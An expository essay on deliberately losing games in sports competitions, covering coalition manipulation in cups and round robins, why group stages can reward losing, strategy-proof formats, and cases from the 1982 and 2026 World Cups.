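# Losing on Purpose in Round-Robin and Cup Competitions, and Why It Is Easy to Plan

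## Cups, round robins and thrown games

Throwing a game means losing on purpose when fair play would have brought a win. Athletes have done this for money, to get an easier opponent later, and to help someone else win a title. *A Computational Study of Problems in Sports* (Russell, 2010) describes how underpaid Chicago White Sox players took gangsters' money to lose the 1919 baseball World Series. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) describes how four women's badminton doubles pairs at the 2012 Olympics, already sure of a place in the knockout phase, tried to lose to avoid stronger opponents in the quarter-finals. All four faced disqualification. *Detecting Manipulation in Cup and Round Robin Sports Competitions* (van Beek and Russell, 2012) gives an example of teams acting together, the Bundesliga scandal in German football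 in the early 1970s, when several teams rigged several matches to influence the final placings.

How much a team can achieve by throwing a game depends on the competition's format. Most sports use cups, round robins, or a combination of the two.

### The two formats

In a cup, also known as a knockout or single-elimination tournament, teams play in pairs along a bracket. The loser of each game drops out and the winner advances until one team remains, so a cup with m teams takes m − 1 games. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues give the men's singles at Wimbledon as a prominent example. It has 128 players, and the champion must win seven matches in a row. Because 128 is a power of two, every remaining player has an opponent in each round. When the number of entrants is not a power of two, organisers give some teams, usually the strongest, a bye, which is a free passage into the next round.

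A cup's seeding assigns teams to places in the bracket. Organisers can seed by rank, so that the best team opens against the worst and the second best against the second worst. They can also draw lots or use the placings from an earlier group phase. *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions* (Russell and Walsh, 2009), the most important work on planning thrown games, distinguishes fixed from unfixed cups. A fixed cup is seeded once, before the first game, so the bracket shows which opponents a team might meet in each round. The paper's examples are the football World Cup and the National Basketball Association playoffs. In an unfixed cup, organisers may seed again between rounds, as the National Hockey League and the UEFA Champions League did at the time of the paper.

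In a round robin every team plays every other team, once in a single round robin and twice in a double one, often at home and away. A single round robin with m teams has m(m − 1)/2 games, so a league of 20 teams plays 190 games, or 380 if each pair meets twice. No team drops out after a defeat, and teams are ranked by total points. The simplest scoring gives one point for a win and none for a loss, with no draws. A team's total is then its number of wins, also called its Copeland score, a term from voting theory, where candidates are ranked by how many rivals they beat. Under some scoring systems with draws or other point values, the coalition's planning problem is much harder.

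### The tournament graph

Planning a thrown game requires some idea of how games would turn out if played fairly. The tournament graph shows this with one point for each team and, for each pair of teams, one arrow from the team that would win a fair game to the team that would lose it.

Suppose that among three teams, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The graph is a triangle whose arrows run in a circle, so there is no best team. The three play a cup in which a meets b while c has a bye into the final. In fair play, a beats b and then loses to c, who becomes champion. But if a throws the first game, b goes through to the final, beats c and becomes champion, and a has given up only a place in a final it would have lost.

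The game between b and c never takes place in fair play, but the plan depends on its result. The graph therefore has to cover every pair of teams, including those that would not meet in fair play. A 16-team cup has only 15 games, but its tournament graph has 120 arrows.

Throwing a game reverses an arrow. Russell and Walsh define a coalition as the set of teams willing to throw games according to a common plan, and let it reverse an arrow only if the team that would have won is a member. Any team can play worse than it is able to, but playing better is difficult. If the coalition consists of a alone, it can reverse the arrow from a to b but not the arrow from c to a, since a would then have to beat a team that is too good for it. If c joins the coalition, the arrow from c to a becomes reversible too, because c can now choose to lose. The arrow from b to c stays as it is, since b has not joined.

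Other kinds of cheating fall outside this definition. In *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy*, Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi (2025) distinguish coalition manipulation from bribery, where somebody influences the results of a limited number of matches, and from tournament fixing, where somebody cheats by choosing the seeding. A briber can target any matches within the budget, while a coalition can throw any number of games, but only ones its own members would otherwise win.

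### What a coalition wants

A constructive manipulation ensures that a particular team, the chosen team, wins the competition, while a destructive manipulation ensures that a particular team does not win. In the three-team cup, a single thrown game is both constructive for b and destructive against c. The chosen team need not belong to the coalition, so b could win without knowing that a had lost on purpose.

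Russell and Walsh treat a team as a winner of a round robin when no other team has more wins. If a, b and c play one another fairly and each finishes with one win, all three are winners. If a instead throws its game against b, then b has two wins, c has one and a has none, so b wins outright. A destructive manipulation must put another team strictly ahead of its target, as this one puts b ahead of c.

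Russell's thesis suggests several motives. Teams might agree to help one of their number and split the prize money if that raises each team's expected earnings. They might also gang up on a team out of spite or rivalry. A coalition would rather throw few games than many, because a long run of surprising defeats looks suspicious and each extra conspirator adds to the cost or takes a share of the winnings. It therefore makes sense to ask both whether a manipulation exists and which one requires the fewest thrown games.

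### Knowing the results in advance

All this assumes that the coalition knows the tournament graph. Russell and Walsh explicitly assume an oracle, a source of information whose workings they leave unexplained, that supplies the result of every possible fair game. They borrow the idea from the study of elections, where researchers commonly assume that the manipulators know how everybody else will vote. In this model, neither luck nor form on the day affects a game, and teams outside the coalition always play honestly. The coalition would therefore learn nothing from early results and can settle its entire plan before the competition starts.

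Real teams know much less than Russell and Walsh's setting assumes. In *Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments*, Chaudhary, Molter and Zehavi (2024) call that setting an important entry point but unrealistic, since it is rare to be certain of every result beforehand. They work with probabilities instead, which one can often estimate from past matches. Efremenko and colleagues are more doubtful and think that even estimates of who can beat whom may be impossible to obtain in practice.

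The criticism matters more for a proof that cheating is easy than it would for a proof that cheating is hard. Match results known with certainty are a special case of uncertain ones, with every probability equal to zero or one. If planning were hard in the special case, it would be hard in general, but an easy special case doesn't show that the general problem is easy. Russell and Walsh's findings therefore concern how hard the calculation is for a coalition that has already done its scouting, and the scouting may well be harder.

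### Easy and hard calculations

Once it has the graph, a coalition could try every plan. If it can either throw or honestly play each of k games, it has 2^k possible plans, including the plan to throw nothing. Ten games allow 1,024 plans and twenty allow about a million. Russell notes that listing every combination can be the simplest and most efficient approach to a small problem, and it would work for a coalition with a handful of games. But each additional game doubles the number of plans. If all 64 players due to win their first match at Wimbledon formed a coalition, they would have 2^64 ways to decide which of those matches to throw, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 580 years for the first round alone.

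For a fixed cup, one method takes about m² steps for m teams. Two teams can meet at only one point in a fixed bracket, so the method never has to compare the same pair twice. Wimbledon's 128 players form 8,128 pairs, fewer than 128², which is 16,384. Doubling the field to 256 players would multiply m² by only four, whereas each extra game doubles the number of possible plans. The method runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency in computer science, which means that its running time stays within a fixed power of the size of the input.

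For many problems, no one has found a polynomial-time method, even though a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, given a list of games to throw in a cup, anyone can reverse the corresponding arrows, follow the bracket through its m − 1 games and see who wins. Finding a list that works could take far more work. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would provide one for all those others. Chaudhary and colleagues proved that the coalition's problem in a cup is NP-hard when results are uncertain.

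Nobody has published a proof that NP-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. This is the question of P versus NP, where P is the set of problems that polynomial-time methods can solve and NP is the set whose solutions they can check. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that the two differ at 96 per cent in late November 2026. Even if they differ, NP-hard problems need not take time that grows as fast as 2^k. Aaronson notes that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that the time needed for a standard logic problem does grow roughly that fast.

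NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. Russell points out that NP-hard manipulation problems are often easy in practice, so a proof that rigging a competition is NP-hard does not show that the competition is safe. A polynomial-time method, by contrast, is guaranteed to be efficient for every bracket and every coalition.

### Losing for oneself and losing for others

Research on thrown games deals with two questions, which call for different remedies. One is when a team gains by losing. *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (2013) studies this for competitions such as the football World Cup and the Olympic Games, particularly for round-robin groups from which the top two advance. In a plain cup, or a round robin that counts only wins, a team can never improve its chance of the title by losing, because a loss eliminates it from the cup or gives a rival a win in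 the round robin. The incentive to lose appears when a competition combines stages, because the group placings then decide whom a team plays next.

The other question is how a coalition can make a chosen team win. Some members give up their own chances to help another team, and a format that never rewards a team for losing on purpose by itself may offer no protection against this. In the three-team cup, a could not have won the title by losing to b, but its defeat still determined the winner.

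Russell and Walsh proved that, for a fixed cup, a computer can find in polynomial time whether a coalition can make a chosen team champion and, if so, the fewest games it must throw. They proved the same for a round robin in which only wins count.

The method for the cup works upwards through the bracket, and the method for the round robin treats wins as a flow through a network. Neither has to check all 2^k plans. Some researchers on voting had hoped that manipulators might fail because the calculation was too difficult. In these two formats, the calculation is manageable for a coalition that knows the fair results, so organisers who want to stop it must rely on the rules of the competition or on detection.

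## How a group stage can reward a team for losing

A competition is monotone if a team can never improve its chance of winning the competition by losing a game. Plain cups and round robins are monotone, but a competition that uses round-robin groups to fill a bracket usually is not. The football World Cup and Olympic badminton have both used this design, and both have had games in which a team stood to gain from not winning.

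### Cups and round robins on their own

Ding and colleagues define monotonicity by comparing two sets of results, T and T′, that are identical except that team i beats team j in T and loses to j in T′. If r_i(T) is i's chance of becoming champion given the results in T, a rule is monotone if r_i(T) ≥ r_i(T′) for every choice of teams and results. The definition uses chances because some rules have a random element, such as a bracket drawn by lot.

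In a cup, team i cannot improve its chance of winning the title by deciding to lose to team j. If the two never meet in the bracket, the decision makes no difference. If they do meet, i is eliminated and its chance falls to zero. This is also true with a random draw, because the argument holds for every bracket the draw could produce and therefore for the average over all of them.

In a round robin ranked by wins, suppose team i would finish with w wins in fair play but throws one game to team j. Then i has w − 1 wins, j has one more than before, and the other totals stay the same. If i still finishes first, or level for first, no team has more than w − 1 wins. No other team would have had more than w − 1 in fair play either, because the thrown game lowered only i's total. With w wins, i would therefore have finished first alone. So a team that can throw a game and still take the title would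 have won it outright in fair play, under any tie-break.

The same is true of lower places. Every team that would be ahead of i or level with it under fair play is ahead of it after i throws the game, so losing cannot improve a team's place in its group.

Even under a monotone rule, two teams that care about their combined chances can gain by fixing the game between them, although some rules limit how much.

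### Where the group meets the bracket

Two monotone stages can combine into a competition that is not monotone. For example, suppose six teams play in two groups of three, and the top two in each group reach the semi-finals, where each group winner plays the other group's runner-up. In the first group, a beats b and c, and b beats c. In the second, d beats e and f, and e beats f. In matches between teams from different groups, e beats a, a beats d, and b beats e.

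If everybody plays fairly, a wins its group, meets e in the semi-final and loses. Now suppose a throws its group game against b. Then b wins the group and a comes second. In the semi-finals a beats d, while b knocks out e, the one team that a cannot beat. In the final a meets b again, plays to win and becomes champion.

By throwing one game, team a won the title instead of losing in the semi-final, and it did not need a coalition. Losing to b lowered a's place in the group, as it must by the round-robin argument, but it helped a because the lower place came with an easier opponent.

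Suppose a team has already qualified and will finish first in its group if it wins its last game, or second if it loses. Let V₁ be its chance of getting through the next round from first place and V₂ its chance from second. If it tries to win the group game and succeeds with probability w, its chance of getting through the next round is wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂. If it loses on purpose, its chance is V₂. Losing on purpose therefore improves its chance by w(V₂ − V₁), which is positive whenever V₂ is greater than V₁, however strong its opponent in the group game is. For example, if w is 70 per cent, V₁ is 30 per cent and V₂ is 60 per cent, the team has a 39 per cent chance of getting through the next round if it tries to win the group game and a 60 per cent chance if it loses on purpose.

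A team that has not yet qualified must also consider the risk of elimination. If it would still advance with probability q after a defeat, losing on purpose benefits the team only when qV₂ exceeds V₁. With the same figures, q would have to be above one half.

Whether the thrown game also helps with the title depends on the rest of the bracket. Take a team that beats one outstanding favourite 30 per cent of the time and everybody else 60 per cent of the time, with three rounds to play:

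- If it meets the favourite in the quarter-final, its chance of the title is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 10.8 per cent.
- If the favourite is in the other half of the bracket and certain to reach the final, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, which is again 10.8 per cent. The team has only postponed the meeting.
- If the favourite has an even chance of going out before the final, the team wins the final 45 per cent of the time on average, and its chance of the title rises to 16.2 per cent.

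The team's chance of winning the title rises only because another team might beat the favourite first, as b beat e in the six-team example. Avoiding the favourite until the final also doubles the team's chance of getting that far, from 18 to 36 per cent. At the Olympics, where the losing finalist takes silver, that alone could be enough reason to lose a group match on purpose.

A group stage tends to reward losing when a strong team has a bad day in a neighbouring group and comes second. That runner-up is then a more dangerous opponent than the group winner, so teams that would face it by winning their own group start to prefer finishing second.

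### The badminton pairs of 2012

The four women's doubles pairs at the 2012 Olympics were in this position. They had already qualified, so losing could not eliminate them (q = 1). None of them needed an accomplice, because the losing pair itself benefited from the defeat.

Losing on purpose is hard to hide in badminton. There are no draws, and one side scores on every rally, so a pair that wants to lose must keep making mistakes. If both pairs want the lower place in the group, each has to try to play worse than the other. A football team that doesn't want to score can hide it by passing the ball around in its own half, which teams also do for honest reasons.

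According to Ding and colleagues, the players were disqualified for deliberately attempting to lose. Many pairs in a group stage may have something to gain from a defeat, and most of them presumably still play to win. Disqualification can deter those who are tempted to lose, but it does not change the format, in which a lower place may still lead to an easier quarter-final.

### West Germany and Austria in 1982

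At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria met in the last game of their group, after Algeria had finished its games. West Germany won 1-0, all three teams ended on four points, and Algeria went out (GhanaWeb, 2025). A win was then worth two points and a draw one, so Austria must have started the game with four points and West Germany with two.

A draw would have left West Germany on three points and sent Austria and Algeria through. A West German win would have put all three teams level on four points, with goal difference to separate them. West Germany and Austria would then advance, unless the defeat was heavy enough to drop Austria's goal difference below Algeria's, in which case Algeria would advance instead of Austria. A 1-0 West German win was therefore enough to send both West Germany and Austria through.

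Horst Hrubesch scored early for West Germany. After that, according to GhanaWeb, the players passed sideways and backwards and tackled half-heartedly while the crowd whistled and an Algerian supporter waved a banknote at the pitch. Skretta (2026), in *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw*, writes that the two teams "seemingly quit playing" after the goal. Algeria protested to FIFA without success. The match is still known as the Disgrace of Gijón, after the city where it was played.

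Unlike the badminton pairs, the two teams in these accounts seem to have settled for a score, meaning that both stopped trying to change a result that suited them. West Germany won the game, and nothing in these accounts shows that Austria could have won it and chose to lose. At 1-0, West Germany did not need a second goal. An equaliser would have put Austria top of the group, but Austria was going through anyway and would have had to take risks to score.

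Teams can settle for a result if each side can read the group table and see that its opponent has stopped attacking, whereas agreeing on a result requires them to communicate before or during the game. GhanaWeb adds that many people believe the two teams had a prearranged understanding. The slow passing doesn't prove this, because the teams would have had the same reasons to play that way even if they had never communicated.

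FIFA responded by having the last two games of each group kick off at the same time. In 1982 West Germany and Austria knew which scores were safe because Algeria had already played its last game. If Algeria had still been playing, a goal in its game might have changed what the other two needed, and a team that had stopped trying could have been facing elimination with only minutes left. Teams still have an incentive to settle for a safe result when the games kick off together, but it is harder for them to know which results are safe.

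### Comparing third-placed teams across groups

Simultaneous kick-offs work only if the teams competing for a place are in the same group. At the 2026 World Cup, many were in different groups. The tournament had 48 teams in 12 groups of four. The top two in each group advanced, along with the eight best third-placed teams, for a total of 32. Third-placed teams had last been able to advance in 1994, according to The Standard's *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* (2026).

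A third-placed team is ranked against third-placed teams from the other 11 groups, some of which finish days earlier. Starting the last two games in a group at the same time doesn't prevent teams from knowing the results of groups that have already finished. To restore the uncertainty, FIFA would have had to start the final games of all 12 groups, 24 in total, at the same time.

Teams in the later groups therefore had better information. Scotland had three points when they played Brazil on a Wednesday, in one of the first groups to finish, and did not know whether a narrow defeat would be enough to advance. Austria and Algeria played the following Saturday, and The Standard noted in advance that they would know exactly what they needed.

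Even without exact knowledge, teams could sometimes see that a draw would suit both sides. Four points were almost certain to be enough for a third-placed team to go through, so two teams with three points each could both expect to advance if they drew their last game against each other. Australia and Paraguay were in that position. The Australian defender Jason Geria told reporters that calling a truce with ten minutes left would be "cheating the game in a way", and said he didn't think his team was capable of easing off.

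Egypt's game against Iran on the Friday was another in which a draw could suit both sides. The Standard expected a third draw to be enough for Iran. The game finished 1-1, but Iran then had to wait for results in the remaining groups.

FIFA had also changed the tie-break for teams level on points in a group, from goal difference to the results between those teams. As a result, more places were settled before the last round. By then, Mexico, the United States, Germany and Argentina had won their groups, and five other teams, including Jordan, were out. If one of the two simultaneous games in a group has nothing at stake, the teams in the other game can ignore it.

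South American football leaders have suggested a 64-team World Cup, which would allow a return to the simpler rule that the top two teams in each group advance. That would end the comparison of third-placed teams across groups. But a team's place in its group would still determine its next opponent, so a team could still be better off finishing second than first.

### Austria against Algeria, 27 June 2026

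Austria and Algeria each had three points when they met in Group J in Kansas City on the last day of the group stage. According to Fox Sports' *Austria vs. Algeria Prediction, Odds, Picks For World Cup Match*, Austria had beaten Jordan 3-1 and lost 2-0 to Argentina, while Algeria had beaten Jordan 2-1 and lost 3-0 to Argentina. Austria's goal difference was therefore zero and Algeria's was minus two. Argentina had already secured first place and Jordan was out, so the result of the group's other game, between those two teams, could not change what Austria and Algeria needed.

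The team that did matter to them was Iran, which had finished third in Group G with three draws, giving it three points and a goal difference of zero. Xinhua's *Austria, Algeria advance to round of 32 after 3-3 thriller, Iran out* (2026) explains that only two places in the knockout stage remained open before kick-off, and three teams could still take them.

| Result | Austria | Algeria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
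| Austria wins | Second, plays Spain | Third, goes out | Advances |
| Draw | Second, plays Spain | Third, plays Switzerland | Goes out |
| Algeria wins | Third, goes out | Second, plays Spain | Advances |

If the two teams drew, they would be level on points and head-to-head result, and Austria would take second place on goal difference. Austria would therefore face the same next opponent whether it won or drew, and only a defeat could hurt it.

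For Algeria, a draw with Austria was arguably better than a win. A win meant playing Spain next, and a draw meant playing Switzerland. Spain was the European champion and went on to win the World Cup (Shafirko, Vesti, 2026), while Skretta describes Switzerland as a potentially easier opponent. If, for illustration, Algeria had a 20 per cent chance of beating Spain and a 40 per cent chance of beating Switzerland, its chance of surviving the next round would be 20 per cent after a win over Austria, 40 per cent after a draw and zero after a defeat. This is a milder form of the condition for losing on purpose, with a draw in place of the defeat.

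The game was competitive at first. Marko Arnautovic put Austria ahead in the 28th minute, and Rafik Belghali equalised just before half-time. Marcel Sabitzer restored Austria's lead in the 55th minute, and Riyad Mahrez made it 2-2 five minutes later. Xinhua reports that both teams slowed down after the second hydration break.

At 2-2 each team had its own reasons to be careful. Austria would have gained neither a better place nor a different opponent by scoring again, and would have been eliminated if it conceded. Algeria would have faced Spain instead of Switzerland if it scored again, and would also have been eliminated if it conceded. Attacking leaves space for a counter-attack, so neither side had much reason to take the risk. One would expect the same slow play whether the two teams had settled for the draw independently or agreed on it.

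Then Mahrez scored again in the third minute of stoppage time. As things stood, Austria was out, Iran was through and Algeria would play Spain. Europe Sun's *Austria get last-minute equalizer vs. Algeria to reach round of 32* describes Austria's equalizer three minutes later, when Michael Gregoritsch headed a cross back to Sasa Kalajdzic, who scored with a header from six yards. That goal put Austria through, eliminated Iran and meant Algeria would play Switzerland instead.

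Mahrez's late goal is hard to reconcile with an agreement to draw, since it gave Algeria a harder opponent and put the supposed partner out of the tournament, though one player may have acted against what others wanted. Kalajdzic's equaliser is weaker evidence, because Austria needed it desperately and would have thrown players forward with or without an agreement. It is harder to tell whether Algeria defended as well as it could in those three minutes. Algeria had a motive to defend badly, since conceding would not cost it a place in the next round and would bring an opponent it may have preferred, but teams that are trying their hardest also concede late goals.

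### Denials and investigations

Both coaches denied any arrangement. Austria's Ralf Rangnick pointed to the last 90 seconds and said that after a 3-3 draw "nobody can assume that it was an agreement", as quoted in the BBC's *Conspiracy or chaos?* (2026). That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the teams had scripted the ending, but it has less bearing on the quiet spell before it. Rangnick acknowledged that a 2-2 finish would have been controversial, according to Futbolizados' *Rangnick y Petkovic desmienten pacto en el épico empate* (2026). In the same report, Algeria's coach, Vladimir Petkovic, conceded that both teams had been somewhat passive for about 15 minutes but denied that they had lacked the will to win. He also said that he had not told his players to sit back, even after they went 3-2 up, according to Prokerala's *FIFA WC 2026* (2026).

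Iranian supporters were unconvinced. The BBC describes online clips in which both teams appeared to make little effort at 2-2. Another clip showed a confrontation between the two benches after Mahrez's second goal, which some took as a sign of anger that he had spoiled the draw. In a third, an Algerian player covered his mouth while speaking to Mahrez. One fan suggested the player was telling him that a win would mean playing Spain. This is a guess, since nobody could hear the words, and players cover their mouths for many reasons.

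A few days after the game, Kabbour (2026) noted in *The Algeria-Austria Draw Left Football's Integrity in Question* that Iran's football federation had published no evidence of an agreement. FIFA had announced no disciplinary action and reportedly did not expect to open an investigation. The news site Khaberni (2026) reported that forged FIFA documents announcing an investigation had circulated online.

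The strongest reason for caution is that the incentive was common. Australia and Paraguay could both expect to benefit from a draw, and so could Egypt and Iran. If a motive were enough to prove that Austria and Algeria arranged their result, it would count against those teams too, including the one that lost out in Kansas City. Showing that a particular pair of teams acted on the motive requires other evidence, such as messages, testimony or play that only an agreement could explain.

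On 21 July, two days after the final, FIFA (2026) announced that its Integrity Task Force had followed all 104 matches and found no suspicious betting or indications of match manipulation. The task force was a group of football bodies, police agencies and betting monitors. Khaberni treated the announcement as a complete refutation of the theories about Austria and Algeria, although FIFA's statement did not discuss their match individually.

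A day later, however, the Council of Europe's *Review of the Group of Copenhagen's Integrity Monitoring* reported that the network had placed 15 matches under enhanced monitoring, particularly in the final round of the group stage, issued seven "yellow notices" and assessed 12 major controversies. The Group of Copenhagen is an international network of national bodies that combat match manipulation, and it belonged to FIFA's task force. The Council did not name the matches, so it is unclear whether Austria against Algeria was among them.

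The notices do not fit easily with FIFA's claim to have found no suspicious activity at all, and SBC News found no explanation for the mismatch. But SBC News' *Discrepancies emerge around FIFA's World Cup integrity claims* (2026) went too far in presenting them as a refutation of FIFA's statement. Foot Africa's *2026 World Cup seven alerts revive specter of match fixing* said they concerned potential irregularities, with no concrete evidence of manipulation.

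Both operations relied heavily on betting data, which can expose people who profit from knowing a result in advance. But two teams that settle for a draw to stay in the tournament don't need to bet. Normal betting is therefore decent evidence that gamblers had not bought the result in Kansas City, though it is weak evidence about how hard the players were trying at 2-2.

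## Which formats remove the reward for losing

A format is strategy-proof if every team has an incentive to play at full strength in every possible situation. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2025) lists this among four standards for judging a competition, along with fairness, attractiveness and how well the results reveal the true ranking. For a team that acts alone and cares only about the title, strategy-proofness is equivalent to monotonicity. Plain cups and round robins have this property. Whether a competition with a group stage can have it depends mainly on how many teams advance from each group.

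### Two places per group

Marc Pauly's *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* proves that when the top two teams in each group advance, no format can remove every incentive to lose on purpose while also meeting several side conditions that Pauly considers reasonable. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) summarises this result as showing that the problem lies in the group stage and that no change to the second phase can make the competition strategy-proof.

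According to the University of Groningen's *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014), Pauly turned tournament designs and the criteria for a good one into formulas, and a computer did part of the proof by checking which designs met the criteria. In the university's example from that summer's World Cup, if Brazil finished second in its group, Chile and the Netherlands would both have a reason to lose their last group game in order to avoid Brazil.

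A theorem like this needs side conditions because some useless designs are strategy-proof. If organisers drew lots among the qualifiers to pick the champion, a team sure of qualifying could gain nothing by losing, but the knockout phase would be pointless. A safe design in which the qualifiers win the title by beating one another is much harder to find.

Organisers can stop teams from aiming for second place by making the first and second in each group play each other in the next round. It then doesn't matter which of the two finishes first. But a team that has already qualified may still care who qualifies with it, because that team will be its next opponent. Suppose a win is worth three points and a draw one, and before the last round A has six points, B has two, and C and D have one each. A then plays B, while C beats D. If A beats B, C takes second place with four points. If A loses,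 B takes second place with five, and A still wins the group with six. If C is the more dangerous opponent, A should lose to B.

Keeping the two teams from each group apart until the final doesn't solve this, because a might still have to beat c in the final. It also brings back the original problem, since a team's place in its group would again determine which team from another group it meets.

### Only the group winner advances

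The alternative is to change the group stage itself. *Strategic manipulation in tournament games* (Vong, 2017) models a competition with several stages. In each stage, players in a group play one another, and the highest-ranked advance. Players want to get as far as possible, and trying hard has no downside for them, so they have no reason to give up a match to save energy.

Vong wants full effort to be an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to hold back. He also wants the ranking of the qualifiers to be immune to manipulation. He proved that allowing only the top-ranked player to qualify from each group is necessary and sufficient for this.

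Letting only one team advance from each group is enough to remove the reward for losing. The rest of the competition then depends only on which team wins the group. As in any round robin, a team that throws a game can win the group only if it would have won it anyway, and it cannot gain by influencing which other team advances, because none does. A cup is the smallest case, since each match is a group of two with one place in the next round.

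With two places, the order of the qualifiers also matters, and it can be a poor guide to their strength. Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin (2018), in *The “no justice in the universe” phenomenon*, give the example of Sweden's ice hockey team at the 2006 Olympics. Sweden lost its last group game 3-0 to Slovakia and finished third, when a win would have guaranteed at least second place. It therefore played Switzerland in the quarter-final instead of Canada. Switzerland had beaten Canada 2-0 and finished above it in the other group, but most observers still considered Switzerland the preferable opponent. Sweden won the quarter-final 6-2 and later won the gold medal. Rumours persisted that it had thrown the Slovakia game, and Peter Forsberg, one of its stars, seemed to admit this in a 2011 interview, though people disagree about what he meant.

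Letting only group winners advance would have serious drawbacks in a large tournament. The 2026 World Cup had 12 groups, and 32 teams advanced. If only 12 had advanced, the tournament would have had 20 fewer knockout games, out of 104 games in total, and four teams would have needed byes. A good team could be eliminated by a single bad result. More group games would also have nothing at stake. Argentina had already won its group when Austria played Algeria, so under Vong's rule neither team could have advanced. They would have had no reason to settle for a draw, but also little reason to try.

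A model in which players want to save effort also supports offering a single place. Krumer, Megidish and Sela study a round robin with four equally strong players and two identical prizes, where effort counts against players whether they win or lose. Depending on the first-round results, a player may do best by losing in the second round, because a loss saves effort and can change how hard opponents try later. This is consistent with the argument that a loss can't improve a team's place in a round robin, since that argument assumes all other results stay the same. Csató (2022), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, notes that the problem disappears when there is only one prize.

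### Places awarded through several competitions

Rewards for losing can also come from the way competitions are combined. European football clubs, for example, can qualify for the same international competitions through their national league or their national cup. *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) shows that a club may gain by losing even when each competition is monotone on its own. The reward in the paper's examples is certain once the other results are known, whereas a team that loses to get an easier opponent still has to beat that opponent.

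Their simplest example has four teams, A, B, C and D, which play two round robins. The winner of each gets an international place. If one team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first. Suppose A won the first round robin and B finished second. In the second round robin, A and C are competing for first place, and B's last game is against A. If B wins, C finishes first and takes the other place, leaving B without one. If B loses, A wins both round robins and B gets the spare place.

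Dagaev and Sonin proved that this can always happen under fairly weak conditions:

- There are at least two round robins, and each offers at least one place.
- There are at least four teams, and more teams than places.
- Each ranking is monotone. A team finishes above another if it has at least as many wins, and at least as many wins and draws combined, and is strictly ahead on one of these counts.
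- A spare place goes to a team only if every team above it in that round robin already has one.

For any rankings and any redistribution rule of this kind, there is a set of results in which some team qualifies if it loses a particular game but not if it wins. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such results are.

The football example comes from the last round of the Russian league in May 2012. The top two teams went to the Champions League and the next three to the less valuable Europa League. The cup winner also received a Europa League place. If the cup winner finished in the top two of the league, the losing cup finalist took that place. If it finished third, fourth or fifth, the place went to the team in sixth.

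Lokomotiv Moscow was sixth with 66 points, four behind the team in fifth, and had one game left, against Spartak Moscow. Dagaev and Sonin suppose that Dynamo Moscow beats Rubin Kazan in the cup final and wins its last league game, and that Rubin draws its last league game. Dynamo would then have 74 points and Spartak 72, and Lokomotiv would finish sixth whatever the result of its game.

| Lokomotiv's result | Second in the league | Who gets the spare place |
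|---|---|---|
| Win | Dynamo | Rubin, as losing cup finalist |
| Draw | Dynamo | Rubin, as losing cup finalist |
| Defeat | Spartak | Lokomotiv, as sixth in the league |

A loss by Lokomotiv would put Spartak above Dynamo. Dynamo would drop to third, so the spare place would go to the league instead of the cup. None of this happened, because Rubin won the cup final.

For countries with one league and one cup, Dagaev and Sonin found a complete solution. Organisers can give a spare place to the league or to the losing cup finalist, and their choice can depend on whether the cup winner reached the Champions League or the Europa League. Of the four possible rules, only the one that always gives the place to the league never rewards losing. Under that rule, if the league offers n places, the qualifiers are the cup winner and the best n other teams in the league. A team that loses a league game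 can only fall in the league ranking. The rule does little harm, since it hurts only losing cup finalists who would otherwise have received a consolation place. Yet at the time most European associations used the same rule as Russia.

Comparisons between groups can have a similar flaw. In European qualifying for the 2014 World Cup, the worst of the nine group runners-up went out. Most groups had six teams but one had five, so the comparison ignored results against sixth-placed teams. Dagaev and Sonin imagine a runner-up that has drawn twice with the fifth-placed team and beaten the sixth-placed team once, with one more game against the sixth-placed team to play. Suppose the bottom two are one point apart and the fifth-placed team loses its last game. If the runner-up wins, the bottom two stay in order and the runner-up counts two points from its draws. If it loses, they swap places and it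 counts three points from its earlier win.

### How often the temptation arises

These theorems show that a format can reward losing, but organisers also need to know how often it will. Csató simulated the 2022 World Cup to find out. He uses "tanking" to mean deliberately dropping points or losing a game to gain an advantage. The tournament had eight groups of four, arranged in pairs, and the winner of each group played the runner-up of the other group in its pair. One group in each pair finished before the other played its last games, so teams in the later group knew which opponent they would face if they finished first and which if they finished second.

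The simulation draws each team's number of goals from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events. Team i's expected number of goals against team j is

λ = 2.5156 × Rᵢ / (Rᵢ + Rⱼ)

where 2.5156 is the average number of goals in a match and R is a measure of strength based on a team's Elo rating, which rises and falls with its results. An earlier study had fitted the model to 192 World Cup group matches played between 1998 and 2018. With the ratings from March 2022, Spain would expect about 1.6 goals against Japan, and Japan about 0.9.

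In each run, Csató's program checks whether the earlier group's winner has a lower rating than its runner-up. If so, the winner of the later group would rather have finished second. The program then adds goals for the opponent in that team's last game, one at a time up to five. If the team drops to second place, the program records an opportunity for tanking.

After a million runs, the average probability of an opportunity was 25.6 per cent for each pair of groups. With four pairs, that comes to about one opportunity per World Cup.

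Csató then tried to lower the figure by changing which groups were paired, which group in a pair finished playing first and which teams met in the last round. The probability was 26.0 per cent when all these choices were random and 23.2 per cent with the best combination. A second measure gives more weight to cases where the gap in strength is large and the team needs to concede few extra goals. That measure fell by 30 per cent, so careful scheduling does more to remove the strongest temptations than to reduce the total number.

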